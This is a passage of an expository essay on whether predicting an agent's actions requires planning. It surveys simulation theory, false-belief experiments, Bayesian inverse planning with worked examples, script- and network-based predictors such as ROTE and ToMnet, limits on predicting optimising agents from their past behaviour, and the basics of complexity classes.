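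Whether predictors must plan doesn't depend much on where the planning happens. The chess predictor Matilda gets its planning from a separate engine, Stockfish. A person who simulates someone else uses their own decision-making, and a person with a detailed enough theory has a second copy of it. Planning takes place in all of these cases, and the alternative is a theory too coarse to plan with, like the short list of facts about the delivery driver's habits.

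### When the predictor's own beliefs leak in

A predictor who simulates someone else also has to set aside some of her own beliefs and preferences, which simulation theorists call quarantine. For example, if she is predicting how an acquaintance will vote and one candidate seems obviously better to her, she has to replace her own preference with the acquaintance's. When quarantine fails, she predicts what she would do in the other person's situation. Simulation theorists expect such egocentric errors to be common because holding back one's own beliefs takes effort.

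The best-known evidence comes from the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Children watch a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and go out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. Five-year-olds usually point to the box, but three-year-olds tend to point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is.

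In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a version of the task to autistic children aged six to sixteen, most of them with average or borderline IQs. Stich and Nichols report that 16 of the 20 gave the wrong answer. Random guessing between two places would produce at least 16 wrong answers only about six times in a thousand, so most of the children were probably making the same systematic error. Nearly all the children in a group with Down's syndrome answered correctly, despite having lower IQs. Gordon's explanation was that autistic children, who engage in much less pretend play, have trouble supplying pretend beliefs.

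Theory-theorists can explain the error too. A child might have learned that people act on their beliefs but not yet how people come to have them, and so might assume that everyone believes what is true. Stich and Nichols also point out that the younger children's error is only partly egocentric. These children don't want the chocolate themselves, yet they expect Maxi to go after it, so they get his desire right and only his belief wrong. It is also unclear whether pretending is the key ability. Four of the autistic children passed, and the researchers expected those four to be capable of pretend play but reported no data on it.

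Four-year-olds made an error in the opposite direction in another experiment by Wimmer and his colleagues, which Stich and Nichols describe. A child and another person both saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then told the other person, who couldn't see the transfer, that one item had gone from the container into a bag. When the four-year-olds were in that person's position, they worked out that the bag held a chocolate nut. But most said that the other person didn't know what was in it.

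If they had run their own reasoning offline, they should have expected the other person to make the same inference. Their answers look more like the result of an incomplete theory, in which people know what they see but not what they can infer. Many philosophers now think that people combine simulation with stored knowledge, though they disagree about which people rely on more.

Adults also make egocentric errors, such as assuming that other people know what they know. A strong chess player predicting a beginner's moves may overestimate the chance of a clever sacrifice because the strong player sees it easily. Being better at planning doesn't correct this error, because the predictor also has to represent what the beginner will miss.

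### A decision procedure without a decision

On the simulation account, Frank and the person predicting him use the same kind of decision-making system, and it reaches the same result in both of them. Only Frank has decided to enter the café, because the system is connected differently in each of them. His works from what he really wants and believes, and its result sends him through the door. When she predicts him, her system works from pretend desires and beliefs, and its result becomes an expectation about what Frank will do.

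A decision procedure can therefore run from start to finish without anyone making a decision. Finding such a procedure inside a predictor would show that the predictor can plan. To find out whether the predictor was also choosing what to do, a researcher would have to trace where the procedure's inputs came from and what its output caused. Whether planning offline is enough to make something an agent depends on the definition of agency.

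The result of a simulation can still affect what the predictor does. If she wants to talk to Frank, predicting that he will go to the café gives her a reason to go there too. Her choice to go is a second decision, which serves her goal rather than his.

Stich and Nichols point out that feeding pretend beliefs and desires into one's decision-making and disconnecting its output from action are also separate abilities. A child who could disconnect the output but not yet pretend could predict only herself and people who shared her beliefs and desires. If she could pretend but not yet disconnect the output, she couldn't make predictions at all, because she would act on the pretend inputs. Given Frank's thirst and his beliefs about the café, for example, she would head for the door herself.

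## Inverse planning: a planner used to infer goals and forecast actions

Gordon and Goldman's idea was that people find by trial and error which goals and beliefs to simulate. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, three cognitive scientists at MIT, turned this into a calculation in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Their predictor runs a planner for each goal a person might have and compares the results with what the person has done so far. It then forecasts the next action, giving more weight to the goals that fit best. They called this inverse planning because it works back from actions to a goal, the reverse of what a planner does.

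The method shows exactly how planning can produce a forecast, but it can't be used to learn whether a trained predictor would develop a planner, because the researchers built this one in by hand.

### The formulas

The predictor starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each goal before seeing the agent do anything:

P(goal | environment)

The planner then works out, for each action the agent could take, the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. In a maze, the cost is mainly the distance travelled. Real agents don't always take the cheapest action, so the model turns costs into probabilities with a softmax:

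P(action | goal, environment) = exp(−β × cost of action) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each available action)

β measures how consistently the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action. The same formula converts a language model's raw scores into probabilities, with 1/τ in place of β.

Once the agent has acted, the predictor updates its probabilities for the goals with Bayes' rule:

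P(goal | past actions, environment) ∝ P(past actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The predictor computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Finally, it forecasts the next action by averaging over the goals:

P(next action | past actions, environment) = Σ P(next action | goal, environment) × P(goal | past actions, environment)

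The planner supplies the first term on the right in each of the last two formulas, so the predictor uses the planner twice for every possible goal, once to explain what the agent has already done and once to forecast what it will do next.

### A worked example

Suppose a walker is at (0,0) on a street grid, with coordinates counting blocks east and then blocks north. Café A is at (0,4) and café B is at (4,0). The predictor assigns each café a prior probability of 0.5 of being the walker's goal. At each corner the walker goes north or east, choosing by a softmax over the negative of the distance that would remain to the goal after each step, with β = 1. Both steps are one block long, so step length doesn't affect the choice.

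For a walker going to café A, a step north leaves 3 blocks and a step east leaves 5, so the planner gives

P(north | A) = e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−5) = 0.88

For café B the distances are the other way round, and P(north | B) is 0.12. The walker goes north, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | north) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

The predictor now runs the planner from the new corner, (0,1). Another step north would leave 2 blocks to café A, and a step east would leave 4. For café B the figures are 6 and 4. The probabilities of going north are therefore 0.88 and 0.12 again, and the forecast is

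P(north again) = 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79

If the walker behaves as the model assumes, this forecast has an average log loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that gives each direction 50%. A second step north would raise the probability of café A to 0.98 and the predicted probability of a third step north to 0.87. A step east would make the two cafés equally likely again.

A predictor could do just as well on the second step with the rule that walkers repeat their last move 79% of the time. The planner becomes useful when the streets change. Suppose that after the first step, workmen close the street between (0,2) and (0,3), and the walker sees them do it. Anyone going to café A must now move over to a parallel street, and it makes no difference whether they do so at this corner or the next, since 4 blocks remain either way. P(north | A) falls to 0.5, and the forecast becomes

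P(north again) = 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.45

The walker's probable goal hasn't changed, and the next block north is still open. The forecast fell only because the planner found that the route beyond that block was closed, just as the delivery driver's first turn depends on a bridge five miles away. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), had used the approach to predict behaviour in new situations and under changed constraints.

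### Comparing the model with people

The 2009 paper reports three experiments, in which volunteers at MIT watched a dot move through a simple maze. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien.

In the first experiment, the maze had three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point.

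In the third experiment, 23 participants forecast an alien's path. They watched it travel to a single marked goal up to four times, and after each trip they rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting place. One path was direct and the other made a detour through a particular spot. In some versions, the alien had made a detour through that spot on every trip.

The researchers compared the ratings with four models:

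- M1 assumes that the alien has one fixed goal.
- M2 allows the goal to change after any step.
- M3 allows the alien to visit another place on the way to its goal.
- H is a rule of thumb, which assumes that the alien is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

The table gives the correlation between each model's output and the participants' average ratings.

| What participants judged | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
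|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M1 failed at forecasting because it always predicted the direct path. M2 and H, which the researchers had to extend for this task, treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more random changes. Only M3 could learn that the alien wanted to pass through a particular spot. It also matched how quickly participants became convinced of this over successive trips.

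M2 fits participants' ratings best in two experiments, and M3 fits them best in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the best model varies because people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they have seen. In support, they calculated how well each model explained the alien's movements, without using the participants' ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings.

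In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as M2, because an agent's latest move usually points towards its goal. The difference came mainly from trials where the wall had a gap. In some of these, the alien walked around the wall even though the gap was a shorter way to goal B, and then took a step that suited goals A and B equally. Under H, the two goals were about equally likely, while participants thought A was nearly twice as likely as B. An alien heading for B would probably have used the gap, so participants seem to have considered the route it didn't take.

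However, H also uses a planner. Baker and colleagues defined it as a version of M2 in which the goal can change freely after every step, so it interprets the latest move using the planner's probabilities. The comparison is good evidence that people consider the whole path, but it doesn't test planning against a method that involves no planning.

A correlation of 0.97 also doesn't show that people run a planner, because different methods can produce the same ratings. Adults have spent years watching others walk around obstacles, so they may have learned to infer a person's destination from cues, without working out any routes. Baker and colleagues say their models are compatible with both sides of the simulation debate, since the planner could represent either a theory of rational action or the observer's own planning system. They proposed measuring how observers plan their own routes, then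 checking whether a model based on those plans predicts how those observers interpret other people.

The experiments also measured agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. The two paths in the third experiment were hypothetical, so there was no actual next trip to check any forecast against.

### Adding beliefs

The 2009 model assumes that the agent knows the whole map, which is why it mattered that the walker saw the workmen close the street. If the walker hadn't noticed, the forecast for another step north would have stayed at 0.79. If the predictor thinks it equally likely that the walker did or didn't notice, the forecast is halfway between 0.79 and 0.45, or 0.62. A step north would then lower the probability that the walker had noticed from 50% to 37%.

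To handle such cases, the predictor infers goals and beliefs together:

P(goal, belief | past actions) ∝ P(past actions | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the agent could see) × P(goal)

The planner now has to work from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the facts, and the predictor has to run it for every combination of goal and belief. With three possible goals and ten possible beliefs, that takes 30 runs instead of three. Baker and colleagues sketched this extension in 2009 but did not build it. They noted that optimal planning with incomplete information is computationally intractable, so a working model would need approximations.

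*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes an inverse-planning model that was working by 2011. People watched someone walk around an area where food trucks were only sometimes present and the walker couldn't see every parking space. They judged which food the walker preferred and which trucks the walker expected to find. The model inferred the same things from the walker's movements, and its inferences correlated strongly with people's judgements.

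In a more recent experiment, reported in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people played a treasure hunt in which they often needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They didn't know which wizard had it, but they could accept a small penalty to watch a computer-controlled player who did know. Watching is worth the penalty only if that player is about to do something informative, so the paper's model forecasts the player's moves by using a search algorithm to simulate them under each possible goal and belief.

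The number of steps the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the number people spent. Three simplified versions, each lacking the inference about goals, the comparison of costs or both, fitted poorly. On one map, after two wizards were added, the other player's path took longer to reveal who had the amulet. People watched for an average of 2.9 steps before the change and 7.0 after it, and the full model's figures were about the same. This is better evidence than goal ratings that people forecast others' actions, because the players had to decide whether those actions would be worth watching. It doesn't show how they made the forecasts.

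### Planners that give up early

The softmax treats every mistake as a slip in a single step. In the café example, a walker going to café A turns the wrong way at each corner with a probability of 0.12, so three wrong turns in a row have a probability of only 0.0017. But people often make one bad plan and then follow it. If one walker in ten settles too quickly on a route that begins with those three turns, the probability of the same detour is about 0.1. A predictor that uses the softmax would greatly underestimate this probability, and might wrongly infer that the walker wanted to go somewhere else.

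In 2020, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, moved the mistakes from the steps into the planning. Their model agent works as follows:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which limits how many states it can examine.
2. It searches for a route to its goal, usually examining the most promising states first. It rates a state by adding the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the cost still to come.
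3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the last state it selected, even if that falls short of the goal.
4. It follows this partial plan, and plans again when it reaches the end or finds itself somewhere unexpected.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the researchers' method for predicting such agents, keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan the agent might have formed to reach it. As the agent moves, the method gives more weight to guesses that match its movements and less to the others. It can also replace poor guesses with new ones. It extends a plan only when the agent has moved past the plan's end, so it doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every goal in advance. The agent's limited planning therefore reduces the predictor's work, though inferring goals can still be intractable in general.

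One of the test games is a maze with locked doors, three gems, and keys that each work only once. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. A perfect planner would never do this, so a predictor that assumes perfect planning can't explain it well. Sequential Inverse Plan Search still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because an agent with a small search budget could easily have made that plan. A forecaster has to account for mistakes like this, just as it has to account for a chess player's failure to see the smothered mate.

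In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs of the game, six of which showed poor or failed plans, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The method's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89. A standard method that treats mistakes as random slips reached only 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the paths in advance. The exact figures are uncertain with so few people, but the gap is large.

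In tests on simulated agents, Sequential Inverse Plan Search mainly saved computation, and that saving largely explains why it was more accurate than the standard method without advance access. Three quarters of the way through a run of the gem game, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time and needed an average of 0.9 seconds per step. The standard method without advance access took 154 seconds per step and was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three gems, because its calculation had not converged. With advance access, the standard method was right 80% of the time.

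The method also worked on real people's paths, with 79% accuracy in the gem game and 73% in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, though the paths came from only five people. It was less accurate when its assumptions about the planner were badly wrong. In the block puzzle, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated agents judged their progress by a cruder rule than the one built into the method, although those agents also behaved more erratically. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, raised this dependence on knowing the agent's planning strategy as one of their main concerns (NeurIPS, 2020).

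All of these tests scored the inferred goals, not forecasts of the next move. Forecasts would be easy to add because the guesses already include plans for future steps.

### Language models in place of the planner

The earlier models require a researcher to list the possible goals in advance. This is easy for a maze with three gems but not for everyday life. Two systems from 2025 use a language model to generate the possible goals.

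In Gelpí and colleagues' system, the language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants. It then reasons from the person's point of view to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

One test used a diner choosing among three restaurants. The diner walks past the first two until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat at the Chinese one. A sensible observer would conclude that the diner likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The system assigned this hypothesis a probability of 48%, out of 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o, the language model used in the system, assigned it 1% when asked directly and 12% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the system assigned the hypothesis only 0.3%.

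Part of the improvement came from having ordinary code, rather than the language model, apply Bayes' rule. The researchers tried seven language models and compared the results with an exact calculation. The results from all seven correlated significantly with it when code applied the rule, but only three did when the language models applied it themselves.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, went further by having a language model choose the structure of the agent model as well. Their system starts with as few mental states as possible and considers only the latest step. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a goal or a belief, or looks further back in time. It rates each version by

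U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α sets the penalty for complexity.

In one test story, a florist sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes, and it assigns a 50% probability to her believing they are fresh. The system then adds her goal and her action, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start arranging roses she knew were damaged.

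Across five sets of questions about mental states, AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on. Versions with a structure chosen by the researchers averaged 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. The much stronger language models released since these experiments may gain less from AutoToM's method.

Although both papers describe their systems as inverse planning, neither system includes a separate planner like the one in the 2009 model. Instead, a language model estimates the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. Gelpí and colleagues' system makes this estimate by reasoning in writing about what the person would do, which may amount to planning. AutoToM's estimates could come from some kind of planning inside the network or from learned associations between goals and behaviour. Bayes'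 rule works the same way in either case. Some systems older than the 2009 model also estimated these probabilities without a planner, using large records of past behaviour.

Inverse planning therefore proves that planning is sufficient to forecast an agent's actions, even in situations the predictor has never seen, given the right candidate goals, a realistic model of how the agent plans and enough computing power. It doesn't prove that planning is necessary, because the formulas require only the probability of each action under each goal, which needn't come from a planner. In the café example, four stored numbers could have replaced the planner until the workmen closed the street.

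## Predicting agents from habits, scripts and learned patterns

A predictor can forecast an agent's actions with less computation than inverse planning requires. It can count the agent's past actions, use a rule that reproduces them, or train a network on the behaviour of many agents. None of these methods requires the predictor to plan on the agent's behalf, and each fails at a different point as the agent's surroundings change.

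### One commuter, three methods

Suppose a woman commutes to her office every weekday. Over 100 mornings, she takes the train on 92 and the bus on the 8 when her train is cancelled.

The simplest method predicts from habit frequencies, or counts of how often the agent takes each action. Every morning it assigns a 92% probability to the train and 8% to the bus. Its average log loss is fairly good at 0.28, but the loss is 2.53 on mornings when the train is cancelled.

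A script is a short program that reproduces the agent's routine. A commuter's script might send her to the bus stop if the departure board shows a cancellation and to the platform otherwise. If the predictor allows a 2% chance that she departs from the script, its loss is 0.02 whether or not the train is cancelled. A table with separate counts for cancelled trains could match that loss, but it would need new counts for every further circumstance, while one line of a program can cover many. The script doesn't include her office or compute where either route leads.

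The third method is a trained network, which is a form of amortised prediction. Its inputs might be data on her last few mornings and the day's travel news, and its output a probability for each way of travelling. If its training data cover thousands of other commuters, it can predict what she will do in a situation that is new to her but not to them.

The simple counts fail when a train is cancelled. If a flood closes both the railway and the bus route, the script still predicts that she will go to the bus stop, but the network may have records of similar commuters who cycled that day. If her firm then moves across the city, next to a tram line that has just opened, the network will probably be wrong too, because nobody in its records has ever taken a tram. A planner could find the tram route given the new map and address.

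### Scripts written by a language model

Someone has to write the scripts. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others’ Minds as Code*, gave this job to a language model. Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a record of what the agent has seen and done, and writes about 30 short Python programs that might explain it.
2. ROTE checks each program against the record and gives more weight to those that fit.
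3. It runs the programs on the agent's current situation and predicts the action with the most weighted support.

ROTE weights programs using Bayes' rule, as inverse planning weights goals. Each program's prior is the probability the language model assigned to its text when generating it. Each program outputs a single action at each step, so ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. This way, a few wrong predictions don't rule a program out.

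Suppose one program always predicts that the commuter will take the train, and another predicts that she will switch to the bus when the train is cancelled. The programs have equal priors, ε is 0.1, and she could also cycle. The train is cancelled on one of the next ten mornings, and she takes the bus. The programs made the same predictions on the other nine mornings, but on the cancelled one the first gave the bus a probability of 0.05 and the second gave it 0.9. The second program is now 18 times as probable as the first, which puts it at about 95%. The probability that she takes the bus on the next cancelled morning is therefore 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%.

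Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. The first is a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent has six possible actions. They wrote ten agents for it. Seven follow simple rules, such as patrolling the outer wall, and three plan routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. Ten volunteers then acted out the same ten behaviours without seeing the code. The second environment is a simulated home in which language-model agents do chores, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

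The researchers compared ROTE with three other methods: behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an agent's actions; asking a language model directly for the next action; and AutoToM, the inverse-planning system that Zhang and colleagues built around a language model. ROTE beat all three in every setting. The table gives the accuracy of the methods that use a language model, each with its best model and settings.

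| Task | ROTE | AutoToM | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed agents in the grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 20% | 34% |
| People in the grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 16% | 18% |
| Agents in the home, next tool | 54% | 5% | 33% |

This experiment is weak evidence against inverse planning. With two of the three language models, AutoToM scored zero on every task, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. With the third, its accuracy in the grid was close to the 17% expected from guessing among six actions. AutoToM also has no separate planner, so the experiment doesn't compare scripts with a model like the one Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built in 2009. All three language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and much weaker than today's.

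Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the volunteers' next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as these people overall, but it did better on some repetitive behaviours, such as moving up until blocked and then down. People were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. These results would be expected if scripts worked for routines and goals mattered for other behaviour, but people were also much better at predicting a clockwise patrol, which is a routine. Because the volunteers were acting out set behaviours, the test favoured a method that looks for scripts, and it provides little evidence about how much of ordinary life is scripted.

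The programs also worked in new surroundings, though less accurately. After watching a programmed agent for 20 steps, ROTE used the same programs and weights to predict its next ten actions in a different grid, and was still more accurate than the other methods. A rule for following walls applies wherever the walls are, just as the commuter's script would still work if she used a different station. The test didn't include a change that made the old rule useless, like the firm's move across the city.

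ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model has to write all the programs. Running them afterward takes little time, whereas AutoToM and direct questioning need the language model to generate new text for every step. Jha and colleagues found that ROTE was orders of magnitude faster over many steps.

A script can still contain planning, since a Python program can include a search algorithm. The researchers discouraged this by asking for short, fast programs that follow fixed rules. One of the programs they published for the simulated home chooses the "Explore" tool whenever it is available, with no goal. But another, which they use as an illustration, has the agent bring toys to the chairs by calling a routine named "move_to_chair", which has to find a route if there are obstacles. The language model may also have to work out what the agent is trying to do in order to write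 a good program, but any planning at that stage happens once, before the predictions begin.

### A network that learned to predict planners

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, showed that a network could learn to predict goal-directed agents without a hand-built planner. Their network, ToMnet, received a full view of a small grid and an agent's moves in a few past runs, but not the agent's rewards or internal workings. One part summarised the agent's character from the past runs, and another summarised the current run. A third used both summaries to predict the agent's next move, the object it would end up taking, and the squares it would visit on the way.

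In one experiment, each agent strongly preferred one of four objects and planned the best route to it through a random maze. Given one past run, ToMnet made predictions that broadly matched the agent's behaviour in a new maze. In another version, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once gone a long way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's predictions about which object the agent preferred were less certain.

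A network trained on many similar mazes can predict what planners will do in mazes it has never seen, in one quick pass. The researchers had replaced the slow calculations of inverse planning with amortised prediction for speed. They didn't examine whether ToMnet had learned to work out routes internally, so the experiment doesn't show that it predicted planners without planning.

They also gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief task about Maxi and his chocolate. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction saw its favourite object, then had to visit another square before coming back for it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent still headed back to the old spot unless it could see the swap. ToMnet's input included every swap, but ToMnet correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent's next move much less, even when its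 training had included no swaps.

ToMnet did not learn the exact limit of the agent's vision. In its predictions, the effect of a change faded with distance, so changes the agent couldn't have seen still had some effect. A planner that knew the agent's field of view would have predicted a sharp cutoff. ToMnet's accuracy also depended on the agents it was trained on. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, some had strong habits and others were more erratic, and networks trained on one kind predicted that kind better than networks trained on the other did. All the experiments used small grids that were fully visible to ToMnet.

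### Predicting from the agent's own plan

Someone with access to an agent can also try to predict its actions by inspecting it or running a copy of it. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried both with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The game rewards planning because a box pushed into a corner is stuck.

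The researchers trained four kinds of agent. MuZero searches through possible moves using a learned model of the game. Thinker also plans with a learned model, but learns how to use it. DRC has no separate model or search procedure, yet it plays better when given more time to compute, which suggests that it plans internally. IMPALA shows no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a network to predict the next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

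For MuZero, a predictor that saw only the board and the current move was right 40% of the time. Adding the line of play that MuZero had explored most raised its accuracy to 87%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the internal states of DRC and IMPALA helped less. The improvement for DRC might come from a hidden plan, but Chung and colleagues point out that the internal states might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Since IMPALA's states helped too, such an improvement is not enough to show that an agent plans.

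A predictor that can read MuZero's plan doesn't have to search, because MuZero has already done so. The prediction may still be wrong, since MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan.

The researchers also ran DRC and IMPALA forward in a learned copy of the game and gave the results to the predictors. These predictions were even more accurate than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the copy was almost exact and the agents always chose their top-rated move. Unlike human brains, these agents take little computation to simulate. Any planning DRC does happens inside the simulated DRC. With IMPALA, the predictor can get information about what happens several moves ahead even if neither it nor the agent plans, because it only follows the agent's choices instead of making its own.

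Predictions from simulated runs depend on an accurate copy of the environment. Chung and colleagues made the copy worse by shrinking the network that modelled the game, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, or displaying the agent's position inaccurately. Move predictions based on simulated runs generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. An agent in a faulty simulation can face positions unlike any it met in training, and may then behave differently from how it would in the real game.

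The plans also helped predict whether the agent would step on a randomly marked square within five moves. The internal states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help with this, probably because the mark didn't affect their rewards and so they didn't learn to represent it. When the copy of the game was poor, neither plans nor simulated runs were consistently better for this task. Chung and colleagues compare using internal states to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does.

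### What past behaviour leaves open

Predicting an agent from its past behaviour has a limit that more computing power cannot remove. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives this limit for an agent that always picks the action with the best expected result according to its own model of the world. The paper assumes that the agent's model is right about what each action leads to in the familiar environment, and that the observer knows these outcomes and the agent's goal. It then works out which actions the observer can rule out when the environment changes.

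One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients and treatment 0 works for half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

The past data show how patients who naturally have this level respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug put them there. The AI might believe a treatment would work for all of them or for none, so it could expect treatment 1 to succeed in 40% to 100% of cases and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two possible models for the AI that match all the past data but lead to opposite decisions.

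In a simple case like this, where outcomes are either good or bad and the observer has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out action b if some other action a satisfies

P_a(z, good) − [P_b(z, good) + 1 − P_b(z)] > 0

Here z is the condition the change imposes on everyone, and each probability comes from past cases in which the agent took the action in the subscript. The first term is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from a, and the bracket is the highest it could expect from b. In the example, the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 if a is treatment 1 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 if a is treatment 0.

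The result depends heavily on how common the new condition was in the past. If 90% of past patients had had that level of blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the ranges stop overlapping once more than two thirds of past patients had that level of blood pressure.

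Observing the agent in several environments or knowing something about what causes what can narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent knows that something has changed and the observer has no information about how. The same is true if the agent is pursuing a different goal from the one the observer has measured and the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related.

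These limits apply whether or not the predictor plans. A perfect planner could work out the best treatment under either of the AI's possible models, but it couldn't tell from past behaviour which model the AI has. But the proofs assume that the predictor has to be certain. A predictor that assigns probabilities can still do well on average if it has good reason to think some models are more likely than others. The limits apply only to agents that work out the best action from a model. An agent that acts from habit may be easier to predict in a new environment, because it carries on as before.

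### When agents don't plan afresh

Someone who thinks accurate prediction requires planning can reply that habits, scripts and trained networks work only when the agent's situation resembles past ones. The results for ToMnet and ROTE fit this claim. ToMnet predicted well in new mazes but did worse with unfamiliar kinds of agent, and ROTE was less accurate in new grids. Whether a situation counts as similar depends on the method. A new maze resembles the thousands of mazes a network has trained on, but a table that lists the agent's moves in each past maze would have no entry for it.

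The counter-reply is that many agents rarely make new plans, so a predictor rarely needs to simulate planning. Jha and colleagues note that when someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, an observer can predict the next few steps from the usual routine without knowing where the person is going. Observers seem to take shortcuts even when they infer goals. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) found that a model biased towards easily predicted plans matched people's judgements better than full inverse planning did.

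Planning can even make a predictor less accurate. Suppose the commuter's office stays where it is, and a new tram gets there ten minutes faster than the train. A predictor that assumes she will take the best route gives the tram 90% and the train 10%. If she keeps taking the train for three weeks without considering the tram, that predictor has a loss of 2.30 every morning, compared with 0.08 for a simple count of her past choices.

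If the office moves, she has to find a new route to work. The habit count now predicts a journey to the wrong part of the city. A planner does better, although her past journeys don't show whether she knows about the tram. To predict her well both on ordinary mornings and after a change like this, a predictor has to estimate whether she is likely to reconsider her route. It could learn to do that from records of when commuters change their habits, without working out any routes.

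## Whether predicting an optimiser is harder than optimising

When the commuter does work out a new route, a predictor has to match the result of her planning. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, provides a way to compare the predictor's work with hers. The comparison is simplest for an optimiser, an idealised agent that always finds a best answer. Predicting an optimiser can be exactly as hard as optimising, or much harder if there are several best answers or the agent knows something the predictor doesn't. Predicting real agents is often easier than optimising, because they take shortcuts that a predictor can copy.

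### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². Finding the shortest route between two places on a road map is in P.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if it can't find them that quickly. One example is whether a driver can visit 60 shops in under 200 miles. Anyone can add up the distances in a proposed tour, but finding a short enough tour is harder. This is the travelling salesman problem. The best algorithms for it take roughly 2^n steps for n stops, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

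PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm that tries 2^100 possibilities one at a time, reusing the same memory for each, stays within this limit.

When the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with the size of the input, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve. In *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) give an example in which, for an input of size 20, n² steps take 4 milliseconds and 2^n steps take about 10 seconds. For an input of size 100, n² steps take a tenth of a second and 2^n steps take 4 × 10^17 years.

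A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE-complete problems are defined in the same way for PSPACE.

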